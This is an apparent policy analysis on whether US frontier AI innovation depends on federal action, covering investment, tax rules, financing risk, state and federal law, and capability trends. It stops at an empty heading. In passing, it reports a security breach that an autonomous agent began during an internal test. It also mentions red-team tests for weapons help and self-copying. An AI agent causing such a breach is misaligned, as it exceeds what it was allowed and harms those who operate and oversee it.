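# Whether AI innovation in the United States would slow without government action

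## The question, its terms and the law in force

American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build many of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. Companies that train them are called frontier developers. Legislators usually define frontier models by the amount of processing power, or compute, used in training. Congress has passed no statute for these models, but the federal government publishes plans to speed up AI. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Donald Trump's administration attributed the country's "tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI" largely to its own removal of the previous administration's constraints.

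That is a claim about cause, and it is true only if AI would have grown more slowly under the old constraints. Similarly, judging what any federal AI plan achieves requires knowing what American companies, universities and users would do if government did nothing.

The question has no single answer, partly because "innovation" and "government action" each cover several different things, and people often cite evidence about one of these things to support a claim about another.

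### What counts as innovation and as government action

Innovation can mean the capability of the best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The yearly rise in the top score is a workable measure of the pace at the frontier, which is set by a handful of companies.

Innovation can also mean how many research groups and new firms work on AI and how many different ideas they get to try. This breadth can shrink while the best models keep improving, for instance if university groups lose their grants and the large companies hire their staff.

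Innovation can also mean diffusion, the spread of AI into use by firms, agencies and people. The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* cites a pilot in Pennsylvania in which 175 state employees across 14 agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise for drafting, research and similar work, and reportedly saved an average of 95 minutes a day. The evidence is preliminary. Even if it holds up, it concerns the use of an existing model, and a government could adopt such tools widely without making the next model any better.

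These meanings are easy to confuse. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast, in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the whole figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is therefore about diffusion and gives no reason to think that state laws slow progress at the frontier.

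Government action also takes several forms. A government can help, for example with grants, data sets, contracts or access to compute. It can remove obstacles, for example by repealing a rule or shortening the wait for a building permit. It can also impose limits, such as a licence requirement for exports or a duty to report accidents. Some measures do two of these at once. The Gain AI Act, a bill of 2025, would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell them to China. This would have limited Nvidia while helping American developers who were short of chips. Nvidia lobbied successfully to keep the bill out of the annual defence package, as Eastland recounts in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, likewise removes an obstacle for companies by limiting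 the states.

Combining the three meanings with the three kinds of action gives nine questions, which may have different answers. Faster permits for data centres could matter a good deal to a frontier developer and hardly at all to a university group, while the reverse could easily be true of a grant programme.

"Without government action" is also ambiguous, because the United States has many governments. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that states had acted because Congress had not, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If Fiefia is right about the motive, federal inaction left companies with more rules than they would otherwise have had. The useful comparison is between a given federal action and what states, courts and existing agencies would do without it.

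### How to tell what a policy adds

This report relies mainly on three terms from the study of public policy. A counterfactual is what would have happened without the action being evaluated. Additionality is the part of an outcome that occurs only because of the policy. A binding constraint is the scarce input that currently limits the pace of progress, so that adding more of any other input changes little.

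A hypothetical firm has $9 billion to spend on data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Each costs $1 billion, so the firm will build nine. If the government offers $100 million for every data centre the firm builds, each one costs the firm $900 million, and its $9 billion buys ten. The counterfactual (what the firm would have built without the subsidy) is nine data centres, so the additionality (what the subsidy added) is one, although officials can truthfully say they supported ten. The public has paid $1 billion, the full price of a data centre, to get that one, because nine-tenths of the money went to buildings the firm would have put up anyway.

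Money was the binding constraint in that example. If the firm instead has $12 billion but the local grid can power only nine data centres, the subsidy adds none. The firm builds nine and collects $900 million for doing what it already planned. A new power line that can feed a tenth data centre adds one without any subsidy. Further lines would allow an eleventh and a twelfth, after which money would again be the binding constraint.

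The effect of a limit also depends on what the developer would have done without it. A rule requiring a safety plan is a very small burden on a developer that would have written one anyway, but a large one if compliance delays a release by months. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how much they slow developers down, as is the number of subsidies for how much they help.

Nobody can directly observe how AI innovation would have gone under different government policy. The best available substitute is to look at times when government gave help, imposed a rule or withdrew one, and ask whether the pace of innovation changed. The effect is hard to isolate because many other things in AI change in the same months.

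### The argument that a plan changes little

The case for thinking that frontier progress does not need a federal plan fits into two premises and two conclusions.

1. Private incentives drive progress in frontier models. Companies train them because they expect to earn money from them.
2. No frontier-specific law holds that progress back. (A frontier-specific law is a binding rule whose duties fall on frontier developers because of the models they build.)
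3. So a plan to remove barriers has little to remove.
4. So progress in frontier models would continue at about the same pace without the plan.

This argument is about the best models and the removal of obstacles. Someone could accept all of it and still think that a federal plan matters for diffusion, or that public money could speed up frontier development in ways that deregulation cannot.

The step from 2 to 3 looks like the weakest, because laws not written for frontier models can still hold a developer back. Reason Foundation points out that residents who object to a new data centre can use environmental protection rules to delay or block it, and that electricity infrastructure tends to grow more slowly than demand. If power is the main limit on developers, a plan that speeds up permits may have many obstacles to remove, even without a frontier-specific law.

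Three states have frontier-specific laws, so premise 2 can be true only if it means that those laws do not slow anyone much, which is an empirical question. Premise 1 could be true of the companies' motives but leave out something they depend on, such as publicly funded research or the freedom to hire foreign researchers.

Nine episodes between 2023 and December 2026 test the argument, each of them only in part:

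- Premise 1, on private incentives: the private build-out of data centres from 2024 to 2026; changes to federal research funding and immigration rules, which bear on how far private progress depends on public inputs; and the pauses that laboratories chose for themselves in 2026.
- Premise 2, on the absence of a law that holds the frontier back: the repeal of the 2023 federal AI order; the state laws on frontier models; Europe's binding rules, as a comparison; and the export-control directive against Anthropic over its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is separate from the executive order of 2 June.
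- Conclusion 3, on how much there is to remove: the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the supply of electricity, building permits and chips.

Conclusion 4 depends on all nine.

### The law in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, the United States has no federal statute specific to frontier models, only state laws. California, New York and Illinois have signed frontier safety laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Consumer-protection and liability law apply to companies that sell frontier models as they do to other companies, and federal statutes on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud apply to people who commit those crimes with AI. Export controls, which are federal restrictions on transferring goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, affect the industry most directly. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the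 law firm Holland & Knight, explains that under a Commerce Department rule in effect since 19 November, sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to Chinese companies. The rule also formally withdrew the Biden administration's export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The distinction between frontier-specific and general law matters because either can burden a developer. A chip licence requirement burdens Nvidia and its customers and may delay a developer's overseas data centre, but the duty does not arise from the model the developer trains. The law could therefore affect AI even if no law were specific to it.

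Much of what the federal government has produced on frontier models resembles law but does not bind companies. In May 2026 the administration was considering requiring government clearance before the release of certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to a Food and Drug Administration review, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The order that Trump signed on 2 June instead set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The administration had finalised the framework by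 August, according to CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its contents as internal controls on models in training and deployment, a team to check them, outside evaluation and board oversight. A statute that required no more than this would probably add little for those six companies, beyond enforcement if one of them broke its word.

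The administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. In March 2026 the White House issued a framework of recommendations to Congress, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) stresses that none of these is a statute.

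Some pending bills could move soon. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte.

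The AI Kill Switch Act goes further and is the clearest example of a proposed hard federal limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Homeland Security Department could order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in compute to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. It applies only to incidents outside structured testing. That would probably exclude the breach OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, since an autonomous agent began it during an internal test.

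Neither bill has passed. Three others are closer to passing. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. They would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so they would add to general law but not create the frontier statute. Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, have said they want AI oversight. Even so, none of the three speakers on the 1 December panel, who came from a state legislature, the industry and a privacy group, expressed confidence that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

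### Who holds which view

The market-led view comes mainly from think tanks such as the R Street Institute and Reason Foundation. The R Street Institute, in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, credits American dominance in digital technology to "permissionless innovation", which roughly means that firms may try things without asking first. It quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time: "We've got to let the private sector cook." But with more than 1,000 AI-related measures pending across the country in July 2025, R Street also called on Congress to impose a moratorium on state regulation or formally preempt conflicting rules. So these writers do see a role for government, which is to keep other governments from interfering. If premise 2 is right, their argument about the frontier mainly concerns laws that legislators might pass later.

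Reason Foundation likes the plan's direction but is more wary of its methods. It calls the plan a departure from a purely free-market approach because federal agencies could consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. In its example, universities could lose access to a $100 million National Science Foundation research programme because an agency disliked their state's AI rules. Deregulating this way would narrow access to research funding.

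The White House favours active federal support, though it describes its policy in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 Trump revoked existing AI policies as "barriers", but in the same order, which CounselStack reprints, he said that continued leadership depended on "the right Government policies". The plan of July 2025 adds support for infrastructure and for exports of American AI. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, which Arnold & Porter list in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration could be right about the effect of repeal and wrong about the effect of support, or the reverse, so each claim needs its own evidence.

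Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wants public investment and stronger competition policy. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, its lawyer Nicholas Garcia says the real constraints are "access to training data, compute power, and research talent" and calls deregulation alone a handout to entrenched companies. He praises the plan's work on evaluating models and on open-source AI. His claim about constraints seems much stronger for spreading innovation across more organizations than for advancing the best models, because the largest companies can buy compute and outbid others for researchers, while a university or a new firm often cannot. Whether public money would also speed up the best models is harder to say and depends on what the largest companies cannot buy.

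Some heads of laboratories, and some of their employees, want the companies to slow down together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both warned about the risks of the current pace, as Israel National News notes in *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. They share premise 1 with the market-led camp, since they too expect progress to continue without government help, but this worries them. Trump replied that the United States cannot slow down without falling behind China and other developed countries. A single company has the same problem with its rivals, so those who want a slowdown ask for coordination.

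## Private money: the AI build-out of 2024 to 2026

The first premise of the argument was that private incentives drive progress in frontier models. The best evidence for it is how much of their own and their investors' money companies have invested. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own much of the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Their capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was about $410 billion in 2025. After first-quarter earnings in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware.

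The amount of private investment in AI doesn't by itself show whether innovation would slow without government action. A tax law of July 2025 makes equipment cheaper, and lenders and suppliers now provide a growing share of the money.

### Why a laboratory spends without being asked

A better model brings in more revenue. Anthropic's revenue is the easiest to check because the company had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (Financial Express, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure for a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure, the largest cost, came to $8.9 billion in those six months, or just over half of revenue.

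A developer that stops improving its models can lose this income quickly, because rivals are often only weeks behind. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in 2026 by some measures, then recovered with new models, aggressive price cuts and more work on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters. Over the same period, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%. Both companies were still growing fast, so these figures don't show that customers switched from one to the other, but they suggest that a lead is valuable and short-lived.

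A hypothetical example with two developers shows how rivalry forces spending. Each earns $40 billion a year, and a new training run costs $10 billion. If only one trains a new model, it takes half of the other's customers, worth $20 billion, and ends up with $50 billion while the other is left with $20 billion. If both train, neither gains customers and each keeps $30 billion. If neither trains, each keeps $40 billion. Each developer does better by training whatever the other does, so both train, although both would be richer if they could agree not to. This incentive doesn't depend on government, and it also makes it hard for a company to keep up a voluntary slowdown alone.

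Anthropic's prospectus describes a similar position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as having AI do more and more of the work of building the next AI. On his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus and commercial reasons to sound ambitious, so I would not take the claim about losing to rivals as a forecast. It is still a reason to spend early, since a developer whose tools speed up its own research also gets its next model sooner.

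Investors pay the costs that revenue doesn't cover. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it in June, by Mowshowitz's account. OpenAI depends on investors much more. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), yet investors were buying shares at a price that values the company at $1.25 trillion, so they must be paying for growth they expect later.

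### What the companies spend and earn

Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the capital expenditure of the four large cloud companies at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times puts it at $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The table combines the Financial Times's quarterly figures with Fitzgerald's list of what each company now plans to spend for the year. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for its capital expenditure.

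| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | over $50bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $35bn | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |

The companies plan to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. They added at least $80 billion by July, and the total has barely changed since. Microsoft's plan fell by $5 billion in October, only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

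These sums are much larger than federal spending on AI. Stanford University's AI Index put federal spending on civilian AI research at $1.8 billion for 2023. The Pentagon asked for about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, much of it for drones and other vehicles. In the third quarter the four companies spent about $2.3 billion a day, enough to exceed the civilian research budget in less than a day and the Pentagon's request in less than a week. Federal money therefore could not replace private money at the frontier, or add much to it, without a budget many times larger. The comparison is a poor measure of the value of public research, which can matter out of proportion to its cost.

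Capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure of effort at the frontier of AI. The same data centres serve Google searches, Instagram advertisements and ordinary cloud customers, and much of their AI work is running existing models for users, which is diffusion rather than innovation.

Of the two leading laboratories, Anthropic has the better-documented revenue. Its figures for 2023 to June 2026 come from its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it reported about $17 billion for the third quarter. OpenAI is still a private company, and its $10 billion for the same quarter comes from an anonymous source who told Bloomberg about a call with investors. The two numbers also aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as the Russian site iXBT explains in *OpenAI заработала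 рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

OpenAI's run rate, its current sales projected over a full year, is even less certain. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion. But according to iXBT, OpenAI told investors that month that it was about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports the same level two months later, with the quarter running nearly 20% below the company's projections. The $50 billion figure is probably the better one to use.

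The two laboratories together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly an eighth of the four large companies' capital spending in the same period. The difference can't simply be counted as a loss, because a data centre earns money for years and the four companies have other customers. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). But current AI revenue doesn't pay for the build-out, and the companies are betting that future revenue will.

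### How much the 2025 tax law explains

Government does help pay for the build-out through the tax code. Companies can deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits, usually over several years. The budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lets them deduct the whole cost in the first year, which is called full expensing. It covers equipment, including servers, that a company acquired after 19 January 2025 and uses in the United States. It generally excludes the buildings that house the servers.

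Total deductions are the same under both schedules, but earlier deductions are worth more because a tax saving now is worth more than the same saving in five years. Without the 2025 law, a company buying a server in 2026 could have written off 20% at once and spread the other 80% over the standard five-year schedule for computers, which actually covers six tax years. The example below assumes a $100,000 server, a 21% tax rate and a discount rate of 8% a year.

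| Tax year | Deduction without the law | Tax saved | Value of that saving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $36,000 | $7,560 | $7,560 |
| 2027 | $25,600 | $5,376 | $4,978 |
| 2028 | $15,360 | $3,226 | $2,765 |
| 2029 | $9,216 | $1,935 | $1,536 |
| 2030 | $9,216 | $1,935 | $1,423 |
| 2031 | $4,608 | $968 | $659 |
| Total | $100,000 | $21,000 | $18,921 |

With full expensing, the company saves the whole $21,000 in 2026. The law is therefore worth $21,000 minus $18,921, or $2,079, about 2% of the server's price. Without the law, the 20% write-off would also have disappeared from 2027, and the same calculation for that year gives about 2.6%.

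The law does slightly more for research. Since 2022, companies had been required to deduct the cost of domestic research, including programmers' salaries, over five years. The 2025 law lets them deduct it immediately again. On the same assumptions, this makes domestic research about 3.6% cheaper for a company that pays tax. Companies must still deduct the cost of foreign research over 15 years, so the law also gives them a reason to do their research in the United States.

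A 2% discount seems far too small to explain a 77% rise in spending, although investment can respond to tax breaks by more than their size suggests. Eric Zwick and James Mahon's *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017) uses the tax records of more than 120,000 firms to compare investment in equipment that gained a lot from earlier write-offs of this kind with investment in equipment that gained little. The write-offs raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10% between 2001 and 2004 and by about 17% between 2008 and 2010.

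If the 2025 tax law had the larger of these effects on everything the four companies bought, their $725 billion for 2026 would have been about $620 billion without it, still 51% more than in 2025. With the 10% effect, it would have been about $659 billion, or 61% more. On these assumptions, the law accounts for between a fifth and a third of the growth. This is probably an overestimate, because buildings, land and overseas sites don't qualify, and because the law applied to most of 2025, so some of its effect is already in that year's $410 billion.

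Neither of Zwick and Mahon's estimates concerns AI. The effect on AI is hard to estimate because every American company got the same tax break at the same time, so there is no similar group without it for comparison. Two of Zwick and Mahon's other findings help to judge whether their estimates are too high or too low for AI. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, which suggests a weaker effect on four of the largest companies in the world. Firms also responded mainly when the tax break gave them cash immediately, which may matter more in 2026 than it did a few years ago.

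The effect on cash is much bigger than 2%. In the example, the company saves $21,000 of tax in the first year instead of $7,560. The extra $13,440 works like an interest-free government loan of about 13% of the price, repaid through higher tax bills over the following five years. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of about minus $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of their capital expenditure that quarter was eligible, the law would have deferred up to $11 billion of their tax. Without the deferral, they would have had to borrow more or build less.

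Loss-making developers don't get this loan directly, because a company with no taxable profit has no tax to postpone. OpenAI mostly benefits through the companies that own the data centres it rents, if they pass on some of the saving. Congress made full expensing permanent, so it would continue without new federal action and belongs in the baseline for judging the effect of any later plan.

### Debt and circular deals

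For years the large technology companies paid for data centres from their own profits, but this is changing. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counted $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing in 2026 by October, five times the total for 2023. This is nearly a third of the investment-grade debt that American non-financial companies are issuing. The Fed compares the build-out to the broadband boom of the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more cable than their customers needed and many of them went bankrupt.

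Much of the commitment doesn't appear as debt. A cloud company signs a long contract to use a data centre that someone else will own, and the owner borrows against the promised payments to build it. Under American accounting rules, the cloud company records the lease only when the data centre comes into use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the venture building it, which keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The European Central Bank (ECB) estimates that eight companies, including Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of such commitments in mid-2026. The Fed, using a different method, estimates over $3 trillion for seven companies.

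Circular deals are a second worry. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker can report $10 billion in sales and also owns part of a developer that looks more valuable because it has more chips. Nobody outside the two companies has bought anything yet. The ECB says in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

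Suppliers can also support a customer by guaranteeing its bills. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, according to a note by the Indian brokerage JM Financial, summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would owe the rent while also losing a major buyer of its chips.

Sceptics conclude from this that the demand for AI may be partly an illusion. If they were right, premise 1 would be weaker, because the money, though still private, would depend more on companies' financing decisions than on customers who want better models. The evidence is mixed. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the year to September 2026, and these can't all be its suppliers. But Nolan's *Anthropic's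 S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies also sell Anthropic its compute, so some of the growth in their cloud businesses is Anthropic's own spending. I think that the demand is real and large, but that nobody outside the companies can say how much of the build-out it justifies.

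The commitments also depend on a lot of revenue growth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

### What a market bust could do

If frontier progress slows without any change in AI policy, the most likely cause is probably a loss of investor confidence, some of which has already happened. In the third week of November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index fell 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020 (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). By 27 November, American chip shares were about 40% below their peak for the year, according to JM Financial.

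The fall came even though Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just doubled to $115.8 billion, beating the company's forecast. JM Financial attributes the fall to higher interest rates, to doubts about the quality of the financing and to "the political permission to build". In the November midterms, voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Shares also fell after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal, though the board has since reinstated him.

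The correction had some connection to government, since the Fed was raising interest rates and local voters were making it harder to build. But neither is federal AI policy, and a plan to speed up AI would have no control over interest rates.

Lower share prices can indirectly stop a company from building. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes how this might happen. Companies find it harder to raise money and postpone data centres. Chipmakers and equipment suppliers then receive fewer orders, earn less revenue and cut their own investment. Some early signs of the first step have appeared. After the sell-off, some lenders grew reluctant to take on more AI debt and companies shelved some planned bond offerings, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.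 JM Financial regards OpenAI's November funding round, which was smaller and cheaper than expected, as the first sign that outside investors are pulling back from weaker customers.

A bust would hurt some companies more than others. Alphabet made a profit of $26 billion in the third quarter and could cut its building plans without danger. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in the bank before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI is the most exposed of the leading developers. The first part of its new funding round brought in $11 billion, about as much as it loses from operations in three months. If OpenAI had to cut back sharply, its rivals would feel less pressure to spend, so a bust could also slow the companies that survive it.

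Croucher argues that the technology can thrive even while many of the companies financing it falter, and that a period of discipline would benefit the industry. This seems right about diffusion, because cheap surplus data centres would help users as the cable left over from the telecoms boom helped the internet. The argument is less convincing about the frontier, where developers have so far improved models partly by spending more on each one. Even there, a slowdown would probably take a year or more to appear, because companies would finish most of the data centres they had already started.

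A bust would also make money the main limit on the four companies, and a subsidy would then add much more than it does now.

Forecasters still expect spending to grow. JM Financial forecasts that the four companies will spend about $935 billion in 2027, up 28% from 2026, after a rise of more than 75% this year. The companies made their current plans before the worst of the November falls, and they will give their first figures for 2027 with their results in late January.

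## The repeal of the 2023 federal AI order

Private money can fund frontier models at full speed only if the law allows it, and the second premise of the argument was that no frontier-specific law holds developers back. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the closest the federal government has come to such a law. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the order had been holding American developers back, the best models should have improved faster after the revocation.

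### What developers had to report

In section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to make frontier developers report on their most powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe current and planned training runs, say who held the model weights, and explain how they protected both. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. These included tests of whether a model made it easier to build biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. Most of the order dealt with other matters, such as consumer protection, civil rights and the government's own use of AI.

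Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so the second threshold covered those who could do a reportable run within a few weeks or months.

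The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law generally requires BIS to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agency learned from them.

In September 2024 BIS proposed regular reporting. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a company planning a large training run for September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to any follow-up. After that, it would have had to report every quarter until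 seven reports in a row showed no new activity.

BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one employee. At a generous $500 an hour, compliance would have cost the industry $2.5 million a year. Agencies have reasons to keep such estimates low, but even 20 times as much would be $50 million, compared with the roughly $410 billion that four companies alone spent on capital expenditure in 2025. BIS also noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

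The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, along with a batch of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed an order that described existing AI policies as barriers. It also directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and called for the plan that became the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

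The revocation freed developers from any reporting beyond the 2024 survey, including quarterly reports that had never started. It did not change the underlying statute, so a later president could send out the same survey again.

### Why Commerce could not stop a model

That statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president prepare American industry for national defence. The part Commerce relied on lets the government demand reports, inspect books and take sworn testimony. Commerce reasoned that military suppliers would build these models into their products, so officials needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure.

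Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule required a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. If a red-team test had shown that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would have had to tell Commerce, but these duties would not have barred it from releasing the model.

The order prepared the ground for stricter rules. Biden asked the Homeland Security Department to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing models that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for the owners of critical infrastructure. A developer in 2024 could reasonably have expected more regulation, and this expectation may have been a bigger burden than the paperwork. If so, it did not visibly discourage investment, since spending on data centres was already growing fast.

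### The pace before and after

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough test. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of the same benchmarks, and harder benchmarks are better indicators of a model's general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The table below gives the top score at the start and end of each period. The first two rows use scores Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026. The third adds GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release two days later. Lee gives its score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

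| Period | Top score at start | Top score at end | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in force, 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 142.7 (o1) | 448 | 13.4 |
| After repeal, to 31 August 2026 | 142.7 (o1) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 588 | 12.3 |
| After repeal, to 3 September 2026 | 142.7 (o1) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 591 | 14.4 |

The best models improved at about the same pace with and without the order. The pace appears to have risen or fallen slightly after the repeal, depending on whether the period measured ends just before or just after one model's release.

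The scores are less precise than they look in the table. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and that uncertainty alone puts the pace under the order between about 10 and 18 points a year. Epoch also re-estimates the whole index as it adds results. An earlier edition had GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3, both about 0.4 lower than in the newer edition. The gain between them is the same in both editions, but combining the earlier GPT-4 score with the newer o1 score raises the pace under the order to nearly 14. Epoch has published both 166 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, and the higher score would make the pace since the repeal 15 points a year.

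Newer models have since taken the record. By mid-November the top two were apparently Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's staff tried both on their own work and that neither met the standard they would expect of an employee, so a high score on the index doesn't mean a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a new statistical method on 4 November, so anyone extending the table past that date would need to recalculate the older scores with the new method.

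### When progress sped up

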